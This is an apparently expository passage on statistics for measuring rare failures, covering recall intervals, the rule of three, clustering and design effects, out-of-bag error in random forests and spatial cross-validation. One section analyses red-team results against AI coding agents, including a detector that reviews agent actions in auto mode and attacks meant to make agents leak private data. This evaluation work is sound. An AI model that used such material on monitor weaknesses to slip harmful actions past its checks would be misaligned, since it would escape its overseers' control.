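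The table gives all three intervals for an observed recall of 90%.

| Failures in the test | Caught | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 71.4% to 108.6% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 50 | 45 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 500 | 450 | 87.4% to 92.6% | 87.1% to 92.3% | 87.0% to 92.5% |

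The uncertainty looks worse as a miss rate. With 50 failures, the exact interval for the miss rate runs from 3.3% to 21.8%, so the detector might miss about one failure in 30, or it might miss more than one in five.

The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of failures, so halving its width takes about four times as many failures. Anglin calculates that estimating the recall of a detector with 90% recall to within 10 percentage points takes about 40 failures, to within 5 points takes 145, and to within 2.5 points takes 562. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, finding 145 would mean labelling about 1.45 million random cases.

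Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval because the exact interval is wider than necessary. Anglin considers both reasonable, though the coverage of Wilson's interval fell to 89% in the worst simulated condition (11 cases and a true value of 95%). The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage if the failures are independent, which seems worth the extra width when overstating recall would be dangerous.

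### The rule of three

A detector that catches every failure in its test still has some miss rate, and the same goes for an attack that never succeeds in a test. If the true rate of an event is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. (It puts the whole 5% on one side. An exact two-sided interval puts 2.5% there, which gives about 3.7/n.)

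If a detector catches 50 failures out of 50, its miss rate could still be about 6%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent failures without a miss. A single miss raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would need about 470 failures.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If a model produces nothing harmful on any of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the upper bound on its harm rate for such prompts is 0.57%. But a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would get the same result 59% of the time.

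The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the harm rates being compared. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs divides the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 0.77, while a single harmful output in the run would multiply them by 1.54. A clean result can therefore be stronger evidence than one failure when harms are common, but it is weaker evidence when they are rare.

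All of this assumes independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

### Effective sample size

The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases from the same cluster, or equivalently the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. For recall, the cases are failures, the clusters are incidents, and the outcome is whether the detector catches the failure. ρ is 1 if the detector always catches either all or none of the failures in an incident, and 0 if its misses fall at random across incidents, even if the failures within each incident look similar.

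Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome. The total for a cluster of m failures has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², which add up to mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With independent failures, the variance would be mσ². Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the effective sample size is n divided by the design effect.

Suppose a test has 100 dangerous actions from 20 incidents, five from each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the effective sample size is 33 independent failures. If the detector catches 90 of the 100 actions, Wilson's interval with n = 33 runs from 75% to 96%, compared with 83% to 94% if we ignore the clusters. Because an estimate from 20 clusters is uncertain, Anglin recommends also multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with 19 degrees of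 freedom, one fewer than the number of clusters. That lowers the effective sample size to 29 and the bottom of the interval to 74%.

As a cluster grows, its effective size rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, an incident counts as at most two independent failures, even if it includes a thousand dangerous actions. If ρ is 0.9 among the ten positive rows before each disk breakdown, Backblaze's 10,300 positive rows count as about 1,130 independent ones, barely more than the 1,030 disks that failed.

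New clusters therefore help more than additional cases from existing clusters. Anglin gives an example with 400 positives, ρ = 0.1 and a recall of 90%. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points if the positives come in clusters of 10, and 9.3 points if they come in clusters of 50.

When clusters differ in size, m should be the average weighted by cluster size. Testers often use the simple average instead, which works if the sizes are similar but can greatly overstate the effective sample size if one incident dominates. If 81 of the 100 dangerous actions came from one incident and the other 19 incidents had one each, the simple average would still be five, giving an effective sample size of 33. The weighted average would be 65.8, giving an effective sample size of about 3.

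### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. The ordinary version draws single cases, which breaks up the clusters. The cluster bootstrap keeps them whole. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, describes it as the only procedure that applies to every model of clustered data. For recall in the 20 incidents above, the steps are:

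1. List the clusters that contain at least one failure, here 20.
2. Draw 20 clusters at random with replacement, taking all the failures in each. Some incidents will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate recall over the failures drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

The same steps work for kappa, F1 or any other score if the draw also includes the harmless cases, including clusters that contain only harmless cases.

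Resampling clusters treats the clusters in the test as if they were the only kinds that exist. Suppose the detector always misses one incident type, which makes up a tenth of all incidents, and catches everything else. A test with 10 incidents has a 35% chance of including none of that type. If it includes none, observed recall is 100%, every resample also gives 100%, and the confidence interval has no width. With a single cluster, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width however well the detector performs.

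Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how quickly coverage falls as test problems come from fewer sources. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 50 templates, nominal 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap covered the true score 97% of the time. Coverage was 93% with 20 templates and 85% with 10. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. For samples of 40 tasks, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one.

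Anglin found similar problems in simulations with about 30 texts per person and a true recall of 90%. Intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true recall about 65% of the time. The cluster bootstrap's coverage stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people and never reached 95%, even with 50. Two alternatives reached 94.7% with 20 people. One was a formula using the effective sample size and the correction for the number of clusters. The other used a hierarchical bootstrap, which also redraws the cases within each chosen cluster, and added an imaginary person with one hit and one miss.

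When a test has only a few clusters, the tester needs information from outside the test. Qiu estimated ρ from 15 other GSM-Symbolic questions and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage with 10 templates from 54% to 93%. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were enough to plan a test of a typical new one. The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage with 10 templates reached only 76%. This weakness matters for security tests because an attacker can often try more than once.

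### How the method reached language-model testing

Survey statisticians have used design effects since the 1960s, but tests of language models seldom included error bars when Miller (2024) explained how to calculate them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If they come in groups, such as several about one passage, he recommends a clustered standard error. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. To calculate the clustered version, he starts with the ordinary variance and adds, for each pair of questions in the same group, the product of their scores' deviations from the average.

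The effect varied greatly between tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so those questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger. Miller also warned against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent. The tester should average the answers to each question first.

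Bowyer and colleagues replied that Miller's formulas are reliable only for large tests. In their simulations of tests with 3 to 100 questions, the clustered intervals also covered the true score too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. A clustered standard error also shares the worst flaw of the normal approximation, which is that it falls to zero when the detector catches everything, because all the deviations are then zero.

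Software followed, including *evalci* (2026), a Python library for calculating clustered intervals from test results. Researchers also began to measure ρ, the correlation between runs of the same problem. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem and two versions of the instructions. ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. Treating the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. For the typical model, unlimited repeat runs would narrow the interval by at most 14%.

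*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar result for models that judged an item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across all 42 combinations of model, instructions and data, ρ ranged from about 0.32 to 0.96.

Variants of one template or rule can be nearly as repetitive as repeated runs. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. Its effective sample size is therefore about 130, which widens the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In Qiu's data, ρ was 0.74 for variants of a mathematics template but typically only 0.034 for programming tasks from the same repository, so a tester can't infer ρ just from knowing that the data are clustered.

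Some researchers now report these quantities routinely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), for example, gives an effective sample size of 407 for 2,400 responses from language models and uses exact intervals where a count is zero. Safety reports include such information less often. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found exact counts of both harmful results and trials for only one measure. None of the documents gave information on clustering.

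### No successful attack in 720 attempts

The Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code used 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, where the detector checks actions in place of the user. An attack counted as a success only if it led the agent to do something irreversible and harmful, such as sending out private data.

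If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. If all runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the nine repeats would add no information, and the 72 scenarios would give an upper bound of about 4%. The table shows some cases in between.

| ρ between runs of a scenario | Design effect | Effective number of attempts | Upper bound from effective number | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
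|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 79 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The last column follows a recommendation by Kaur, who considers putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula only a rough approximation. The design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the bound depends on the probability of seeing no events. A beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly, assuming that each scenario has its own success rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, the first clean run of a scenario counts fully, the second as half a run, the third as a third, and so on. Ten clean runs therefore count as 2.93 independent runs, and the whole test counts as 211 independent attempts rather than 131.

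We can't tell from the data which row applies, because estimating ρ means comparing the variation between scenarios with the variation within them, and here there is neither. The value has to come from elsewhere. In the two studies above where models repeated the same problem or judgement, ρ ranged from about 0.32 to 0.96. Those values would give a bound between about 1.0% and 3.7% in the beta-binomial model, but the studies used ordinary tasks rather than attacks. The same scenarios did work against another agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with its automatic review switched on and in 137 (19.03%) with full access. The counts for each scenario would give an estimate of ρ for that agent, though Qiu warns that ρ can differ from one model to another.

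Even the 4% bound holds only if the 72 scenarios are independent. If they were variations on 12 ideas, and all variations of an idea had the same outcome, the bound would be 22%. Qiu's mathematics problems have this kind of hidden structure, since their 250 templates come from only 100 original questions. Pooling the three Claude models into 2,160 attempts doesn't help either, because they were all tested on the same scenarios.

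The bound also applies to the model and the detector together, so it is weak evidence of the detector's own recall. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, there were two successes. In that case the detector had about two attacks to stop, and by the calculation behind the rule of three, catching two out of two is compatible with a recall as low as 22%. The detector had more to catch in Anthropic's other tests of auto mode.

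Finally, the bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking test cases to real ones, a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in use, because every real failure could be of a kind that the test almost never samples. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among those tested. Attacks tuned against the current models and their detector would come from a different population of scenarios, so more runs of the original 72 would not show how often such attacks succeed.

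## Experiments on out-of-bag error

Failures are often too scarce to spare any for a separate test set. A random forest's out-of-bag error seems to avoid this problem. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample of n random draws with replacement from the n cases, then votes only on its out-of-bag cases, the ones its sample missed. Each case's predicted class is the majority vote of the trees that did not train on it.

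When a bootstrap sample is drawn from n cases, each draw misses a given case with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this probability approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, the figure in the title of SAS's *The average bootstrap sample omits 36.8% of the data* (2017). With 100 cases, it is already 36.6%. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 trees therefore omit any given case and can vote on its out-of-bag prediction.

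Breiman noted that the out-of-bag estimate slightly overstates the forest's error because only about a third of the trees vote on each case, but that this bias disappears if the forest has enough trees. He otherwise considered the estimate unbiased, and cited his earlier experiments in which it was as accurate as a test set the size of the training set. It also takes less computation than tenfold cross-validation, which requires growing ten forests instead of one.

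An error estimate for a random forest can describe either the error of the particular forest the tester has grown or the average error of forests that the same method would grow from other samples. In simulations, Krupkin and Hardin (2023), in *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*, found that estimates were on average closer to the error of the particular forest, which is what an operator wants to know. However, their data had independent cases and two classes of equal size, and data on rare failures seldom have either property.

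### Errors in each class

Like accuracy, the overall out-of-bag error is not very informative when failures are rare. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2012), in *An AUC-based Permutation Variable Importance Measure for Random Forests*, point out that when the smaller class makes up 5% of the data, a forest may assign every case to the larger class and still have an error of only 5%. Such a forest misses every failure, and its error equals their prevalence. The tester therefore needs the out-of-bag miss rate and false-positive rate separately.

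Class imbalance can also distort feature rankings based on out-of-bag error. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the out-of-bag cases and see how much the error rises. If the forest always predicts the larger class, shuffling changes nothing and every feature looks useless. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix simulated data with between 50% and 1% of cases in the smaller class. As the imbalance grew, the standard measure became worse at separating relevant features from irrelevant ones, and a version based on the area under the ROC curve did better.

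When the data contain very few failures, some trees may train on none and so label every case harmless. If k of the n cases are failures, a bootstrap sample includes none of them with probability (1 − k/n)ⁿ, or about e^−k. That is 37% for one failure, 5% for three, 0.7% for five and 0.005% for ten.

Trees trained on no failures are more common among the trees that vote on a failure than in the whole forest. In the out-of-bag estimate, a tree votes on a failure only if its training sample missed that failure, so it can have trained on at most k − 1 of the k failures in the data. With three failures, about 5% of all trees trained on none, compared with 13.5% of the trees that vote on any given failure. The out-of-bag miss rate is therefore higher than the miss rate on new cases, where all the trees vote. The effect is negligible with ten failures, though an estimate of recall from so few is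 still very uncertain.

### When the estimate is too high

Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, studied a broader form of this bias. They simulated datasets with 10, 100 or 1,000 features and between 20 and 1,000 cases. In some settings no feature was related to the class, and in others a few were. They grew 1,000 trees per forest, repeated each setting 500 times, and measured the true error on 10,000 new cases.

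With two equal classes and features that are pure noise, the true error is 50%. With 20 cases and 1,000 features, the out-of-bag error was 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the true error, depending on how many features each branching point could choose from. The gap was smaller with 100 cases and had almost disappeared with 1,000. It was also smaller when some features were informative. Tenfold cross-validation had the same bias.

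They then used six real genetic datasets from cancer patients, with 2,000 to 7,129 features. They trained each forest on only 20 or 30 cases and tested it on other cases from the same dataset. The out-of-bag error was about five percentage points too high.

Guesses between two equally sized classes should be wrong half the time, so an error above 50% means that the votes lean toward the wrong class. When the features carry little information, a tree tends to predict whichever class is more common in its sample. Suppose there are ten cases from class A and ten from class B, and each tree trains on 12 of the 20. (Janitza and Hornung drew 63.2% of the cases without replacement.) A tree votes only on cases outside its sample, so if it votes on a case from class A, its sample came from the other nine A's and the ten B's. Such a sample contains more B's than A's 43% of the time, and more A's than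 B's only 22% of the time. Most trees with unequal samples therefore tend to predict B, the wrong class.

With 100 cases, the same calculation gives 55% versus 45%, and with 1,000 cases it gives 49% versus 46%. This problem doesn't affect new cases, because all the trees vote on them and the two tendencies cancel out.

The bias in out-of-bag error was worst when there were many weak features that were uncorrelated with each other, because the trees' predictions then depend most on class sizes. Replacing the error rate with the area under the ROC curve doesn't help, because the out-of-bag estimate of that area is too low for the same reason.

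In imbalanced data, nearly all trees favour the larger class, whichever case is left out of their sample, so the bias shrinks. Janitza and Hornung found little bias when the smaller class had 30% of the cases, and hardly any when it had about 17%. They call the second setting "extremely unbalanced", but 17% is 1,700 times the prevalence in the running example. Even their smallest datasets in that setting had about ten cases in the smaller class, whereas a dataset of 1,000 cases with a prevalence of 0.1% would have one. Their result doesn't show how out-of-bag error behaves when failures are that rare.

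### Choosing how many failures each tree gets

The usual remedy is to fix the number of cases each tree gets from each class. In stratified sampling, every tree trains on the same share of each class, for instance 63.2% of the failures and 63.2% of the harmless cases. The mix of classes then does not depend on which cases a tree's sample leaves out. Every tree also trains on at least one failure, as long as the data contain two or more.

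Janitza and Hornung report that Mitchell tried stratified sampling in 2011, on balanced samples of fewer than 60 cases, and found that it removed most of the bias. Mitchell also found that drawing with replacement made the bias worse, and advised treating the ordinary out-of-bag error only as an upper bound on the true error. That advice is reasonable for small samples of independent cases but can be badly wrong for clustered ones. In Janitza and Hornung's broader simulations, stratified sampling gave nearly unbiased estimates in most settings, though the estimates were still somewhat too high when many features were informative.

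Stratified sampling improves the estimate but doesn't make the forest better at finding rare failures. With 100 dangerous actions in a million, each tree would train on 63 dangerous actions and about 632,000 harmless ones. *Using Random Forest to Learn Imbalanced Data* (Chen, Liaw and Breiman, 2004) introduced the balanced random forest, which gives each tree the same number of cases from each class.

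Janitza and Hornung tested a version of balanced sampling on their data where the smaller class made up 17% of cases. Each tree received three quarters of the smaller class and the same number of cases from the larger one. Compared with stratified sampling, the balanced forests classified the smaller class considerably better and the larger class slightly worse. But when there were only ten features, two of them informative, the balanced forests made many errors on the larger class. With both methods, the out-of-bag error in each class was almost the same as the error on new cases.

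When failures are much rarer, balanced sampling uses only a small part of the harmless data. In the running example, each tree would train on 75 dangerous and 75 harmless actions, so even 1,000 trees would use at most 75,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Some unusual kinds of harmless action might never appear in training and could cause false alarms later. The out-of-bag false-positive rate should reveal this problem if the cases are independent, because nearly every tree can vote on nearly every harmless action.

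Developers often try several settings, such as the number of features available at each branching point, and report the lowest out-of-bag error. That figure is too low because the lowest of several noisy estimates is partly luck. In Janitza and Hornung's simulation with 20 cases and 1,000 features, this downward bias nearly cancelled the upward bias of ordinary sampling. Stratified sampling had no upward bias to offset it, so the reported error was much too low. Growing a new forest with the chosen setting and reporting that forest's error removed most of the downward bias.

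### What balanced sampling does to probabilities

In a balanced forest, a vote share of 90% doesn't mean a 90% chance of failure, because the trees train on data in which half the cases are failures. *AutoRegressive Planet Search* (2019), a paper on finding planets around other stars, notes that discarding cases from the larger class preserves the ranking of the scores but distorts them as probabilities.

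As with precision, we can correct for the sampling by converting the odds. If the training sample keeps all the failures and a share β of the harmless cases, we multiply the forest's odds by β. In the running example, keeping 100 of the 999,900 harmless actions makes β about 0.0001. A vote share of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 10,000, or a probability of about 0.09%. A vote share of 99% becomes a probability of about 1%. A unanimous vote for failure has infinite odds, so its probability stays at 100% however small β is.

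Small differences near the top of the scale therefore become very large after correction. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows that, for forests trained on undersampled data, the prevalence implied by the corrected probabilities still depended on how many harmless cases the sample had kept and how many features each branching point could choose from. Forests that consider more features at each point give more extreme vote shares, and the correction exaggerates the difference. The paper recommends calibration methods that learn from data, since they can also adjust for the forest's distortions.

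The same paper reports that decision trees can be biased toward the smaller class, contrary to most earlier work. Janitza and Hornung attribute the upward bias they measured in out-of-bag error to trees favouring the larger class. The bias is real either way, but their explanation may not apply to every kind of data.

### When the estimate is too low

Breiman's argument requires independent cases. Suppose instead that the data come in clusters of m rows, such as the daily records of one disk, and that each tree's sample draws rows one at a time. An out-of-bag row has m − 1 siblings, and the sample misses each of them with a probability of about 0.37. The probability that the tree has trained on at least one sibling is therefore about

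1 − 0.37^(m−1)

The probability that an out-of-bag row has at least one other row from its cluster in the tree's bootstrap sample is 63% for clusters of two, 86% for three, 98% for five and over 99.9% for ten. At Backblaze's average of 88 daily rows per drive, it is practically certain.

Trees in a random forest usually keep splitting until each leaf contains only one class. An out-of-bag row that closely resembles a sibling tends to reach the same leaf and receive the sibling's label. If the two have the same label, the vote is correct, even if the tree has learned nothing that applies to other disks.

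Karpievitch, Hill and colleagues (2009), in *An Introspective Comparison of Random Forest-Based Classifiers*, studied this in mass spectrometry data, where laboratories often measure the same blood sample several times. They simulated 10 to 100 subjects, half of them diseased, with 2 to 10 measurements each. Only three of the 185 features differed between diseased and healthy subjects. The correlation between measurements from the same subject ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

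The experiments compared an ordinary forest with one trained on each subject's average and one that used subject-level bootstrapping. For the last, each tree trains on a cluster bootstrap sample, with the subjects as clusters. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the subjects, and a tree can vote on a subject only if it trained on none of that subject's measurements.

On 100 new subjects, the ordinary forest and the subject-level forest were about equally accurate. The forest trained on averages was up to 15 percentage points less accurate when there were only ten training subjects. Clustering did not noticeably reduce the ordinary forest's accuracy, but it made the forest's out-of-bag error severely underestimate the true error.

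Karpievitch and colleagues also tested the three methods on 507 spectra from 38 people, 30 of whom had cancer of the esophagus. They repeatedly trained on 26 people and tested on the other 12, and in the median split all three forests classified everyone correctly. They conclude that an ordinary forest is acceptable for clustered data, provided that the error rate comes from a separate test set. That test set has to contain people who were not in the training data.

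Subject-level bootstrapping in effect turns the out-of-bag error into a grouped test, and Karpievitch and colleagues consider the result unbiased. When failures are rare, however, the number of clusters that contain a failure matters more than the total number of failures. If all the dangerous actions come from three incidents, about 5% of trees will train on no dangerous actions, even if each incident contains hundreds. Of the trees that vote on each of these incidents, 13.5% will have trained on none. The simulations had equal numbers of diseased and healthy subjects, so they don't test this situation.

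R has a function that makes predictions for out-of-bag clusters, but R Documentation's *Random forests estimate of predictive accuracy for clustered data* describes the method as clumsy and inefficient.

### Siblings with opposite labels

Clusters can also make the out-of-bag error too high. Mitchell, Wulff and Gunst (2016), in *Random Forest for Paired Data*, simulated data in which each person contributed one sample to each class, such as one of cancerous tissue and one of healthy tissue. All 400 features were noise, so the true error was 50%. The out-of-bag error was often above 95% and sometimes reached 100%.

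As before, an out-of-bag sample tends to receive the label of its sibling, but here that label is always wrong. The error rose with the correlation within pairs. Cross-validation that left out one sample at a time had the same bias, but leaving out one person at a time corrected it.

Disk data contain siblings with the same label and siblings with opposite labels. If the last ten days before a breakdown count as positive, the row from ten days before closely resembles both the row from nine days before, which is also positive, and the row from eleven days before, which is negative. Most positive rows are next to other positive rows, so siblings probably make the miss rate look too low overall. A test set that pairs each dangerous command with an almost identical harmless one would behave more like the tissue samples.

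### Copies and codes made before the bootstrap

Developers often copy rare failures to balance the classes. If they do this before growing the forest, each failure and its copies form a cluster of identical rows.

Adding even one copy of each failure makes the out-of-bag estimate of recall worthless. About 63% of the trees that vote on one copy have trained on the other. A fully grown tree classifies an identical row correctly, unless a harmless case has exactly the same features. These trees form a majority, so out-of-bag recall will be about 100% even if the features are random numbers. In the running example, balancing the classes would take about 10,000 copies of each dangerous action.

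Creating artificial failures by blending real ones can cause a milder version of this problem, as can oversampling before an ordinary train-test split. Balanced sampling avoids it because any repeats arise within a tree's own sample, and a tree votes on a failure only if it has not trained on any copy of it.

Converting categories into numbers can leak labels too. A disk-failure detector might use the drive model as a feature, and one common method numbers the drive models in order of the share of their rows that are failures. If the developer calculates these shares from all the data before sampling rows for each tree, every out-of-bag row's label has helped determine that row's own code. If a drive model has only one row, its code fully reveals that row's label.

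*Out of (the) bag* (2024) tested this on random data. Each case had one of three labels and belonged to one of up to 200 categories that were unrelated to the label, so the true error was 67%. When the program numbered the categories alphabetically, the out-of-bag error was also 67%. When it ordered them by outcome, the out-of-bag error fell below 67%, and it fell further with more categories, fewer cases or more features. The error on separate test data stayed at 67%, except in the smallest datasets, which had 20 cases.

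The R package ranger can do this kind of encoding internally before it draws each tree's sample, so users may not realise that it affects the error estimate. The remedy is to calculate the codes separately within each tree's sample, or to estimate the error on a test set that was left out of the encoding.

Mitchell, Wulff and Gunst found a similar leak when they subtracted each person's average from that person's two samples. The two adjusted values are exact opposites, so a tree trained on one sample contains information about the other. This time the out-of-bag error was far too low, and leaving out one person at a time again corrected it.

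### Which bias to expect

The upward bias in independent data fades as the dataset grows. It was about five points in real data with 20 or 30 training cases, and almost absent in simulations with 1,000. The downward bias from clusters doesn't fade like this. Collecting more rows from the same disks makes it worse, because each row then has more siblings.

The out-of-bag miss rate is therefore likely to be too low for disk records and logs of agents' actions, because these datasets are large and most siblings have the same label. This conclusion is based on the mechanism, since none of these experiments combined clusters with a prevalence as low as 0.1%. The miss rate is more likely to be too high in a small medical study with one sample per patient and groups of similar size, or in data made up of pairs with opposite labels. It may also be too high when there are only three or four failures,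 but chance then matters more than bias.

To check whether clustering distorts the out-of-bag miss rate, a tester can grow the forest twice, sampling rows the first time and whole clusters the second, and compare the two rates. Karpievitch and colleagues found that the two kinds of forest performed about equally well on new subjects, so a large gap would mostly come from how the error is estimated, not from a difference between the forests. This check needs clusters with clear boundaries. Neighbouring slopes don't form such clusters, so people who test landslide maps often use spatial cross-validation instead.

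## Simulations of cross-validation on clustered and spatial data

In some studies of spatial cross-validation, the researchers know the true values because they simulated the landscape or treated an existing map as correct. They train a model on a sample of locations, estimate its error by cross-validation, and compare that estimate with the model's actual error.

Most of these studies predict a quantity, such as the mass of living plants per hectare (biomass), rather than a class. They report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, so an optimistic estimate is one that is too low.

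### How neighbours inflate a score

Values at nearby places tend to be more alike than values at distant places, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. A variogram measures this pattern by plotting how much the values at pairs of places differ, on average, at each distance. The curve usually levels off at a distance called the range, beyond which the value at one place is of little use for predicting the value at the other.

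A model can exploit autocorrelation without learning anything about causes. For example, it could copy the value of the nearest training point. If the values at the two points have a correlation of c and a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error is 2(1 − c)s². With c = 0.9, the RMSE is 0.45s. With c = 0, it is 1.41s, which is worse than the RMSE of s from predicting the average everywhere.

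If the training points lie in tight groups, with c = 0.9 between neighbours, nearly every test point under random folds has a close neighbour in the training data, so the estimated RMSE is about 0.45s. The true RMSE is three times as high on most of the map, which is beyond the range of any group.

A random forest can copy the labels of nearby training points even when coordinates are not among its inputs. Rainfall and elevation vary smoothly across space, so a combination of such features can identify a location. A landslide detector may then learn which valleys slid in the past rather than what makes a slope slide.

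The size of the effect depends on the strength of the autocorrelation and on where the training points are. In the simulations of *Exploring the impact of spatial autocorrelation on optimistic bias in cross-validation* (2025), random folds overestimated performance when autocorrelation was strong or moderate, but not when it was weak. If the training points are a random sample of the whole map, the unlabelled places also have close neighbours among them, so copying from neighbours works as well there as it did in the test.

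### Keeping test points away from training points

Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*, compared random folds with several procedures that separate the test points from the training points:

- Spatial blocks divide the map into a grid. The tester holds out one square at a time, or several together.
- Leave-one-cluster-out uses an algorithm to group the points by their coordinates, then holds out one group at a time. The groups follow the data better than a grid does, but their boundaries can change from run to run.
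- An exclusion buffer removes training points within a set distance of the test points. Without it, a test point at the edge of a block may have a training neighbour just across the line.
- Buffered leave-one-out tests a single point at a time, with a buffer around it.
- Leave-one-disc-out tests all the points within a circle, again with a buffer.

Mahoney and colleagues extended a simulation by Roberts and colleagues, whose 2017 paper recommended holding out whole blocks when data have a spatial or other dependence structure. They generated 100 landscapes of 2,500 cells each, all by the same rules. On each landscape, they trained a random forest using three features that helped determine the outcome and four that were spatially smooth noise. They defined each forest's true error as its error on the other 99 landscapes.

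| Procedure | Mean RMSE | Runs within the target range |
|---|---|---|
| True error on other landscapes | 0.715 | 90% |
| Leave-one-cluster-out | 0.743 | 37% |
| Spatial blocks | 0.664 | 28% |
| Leave-one-disc-out | 0.641 | 32% |
| Random folds | 0.440 | 2% |
| Buffered leave-one-out | 0.429 | 1% |
| Testing on the training data | 0.189 | 0% |

Random folds understated the error by 38% on average. The procedures that held out whole areas came much closer on average, but most of their individual runs still fell outside the target range, which is the middle 90% of the true errors.

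These figures average over good and bad settings. With the best settings, about 60% of runs fell within the target range. One of these settings, nine blocks with a buffer 24% as wide as the map, gave a mean RMSE of 0.738. The best settings put the centre of the test area 24% to 41% of the map's width away from the training data, while the outcome's autocorrelation range averaged 25% of that width. Dividing the map into only two blocks or clusters removed too much training data and made the estimates pessimistic.

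### The case against spatial folds

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They treated a biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 evenly spaced samples, 500 random samples and 500 clustered samples, each with 500 cells. For each sample, they trained a random forest on 28 features and compared the cross-validated RMSE with the RMSE over the entire map.

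Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates for the evenly spaced and random samples but overestimated performance for the clustered ones. Spatial folds and buffered leave-one-out underestimated it under all three sampling designs.

The buffer's size helps explain this. Wadoux and colleagues set its radius to 350 km, slightly more than the range, as earlier advocates of spatial cross-validation had done. A circle of that radius covers a quarter of the study area. With 500 random training points, locations on the map are on average only about 28 km from the nearest one. Buffered leave-one-out therefore tested the model at least 350 km from any training point, where it would almost never have to predict.

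Wadoux and colleagues argue that spatial cross-validation has to place test points far enough from the training points to be independent of them, but that the model is then tested under conditions absent from the training data. They prefer to draw a new probability sample, in which every location has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In their experiment, 500 new random cells gave unbiased estimates with little variation.

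Autocorrelation doesn't bias this estimate, even though some of those cells lie right next to training points, which spatial folds are meant to prevent. The map's errors are fixed once the model has made its predictions, and the only random step is the choice of test places. If 30% of the map is close to a training point, about 30% of the test places will be too, and they should count for 30% of the result.

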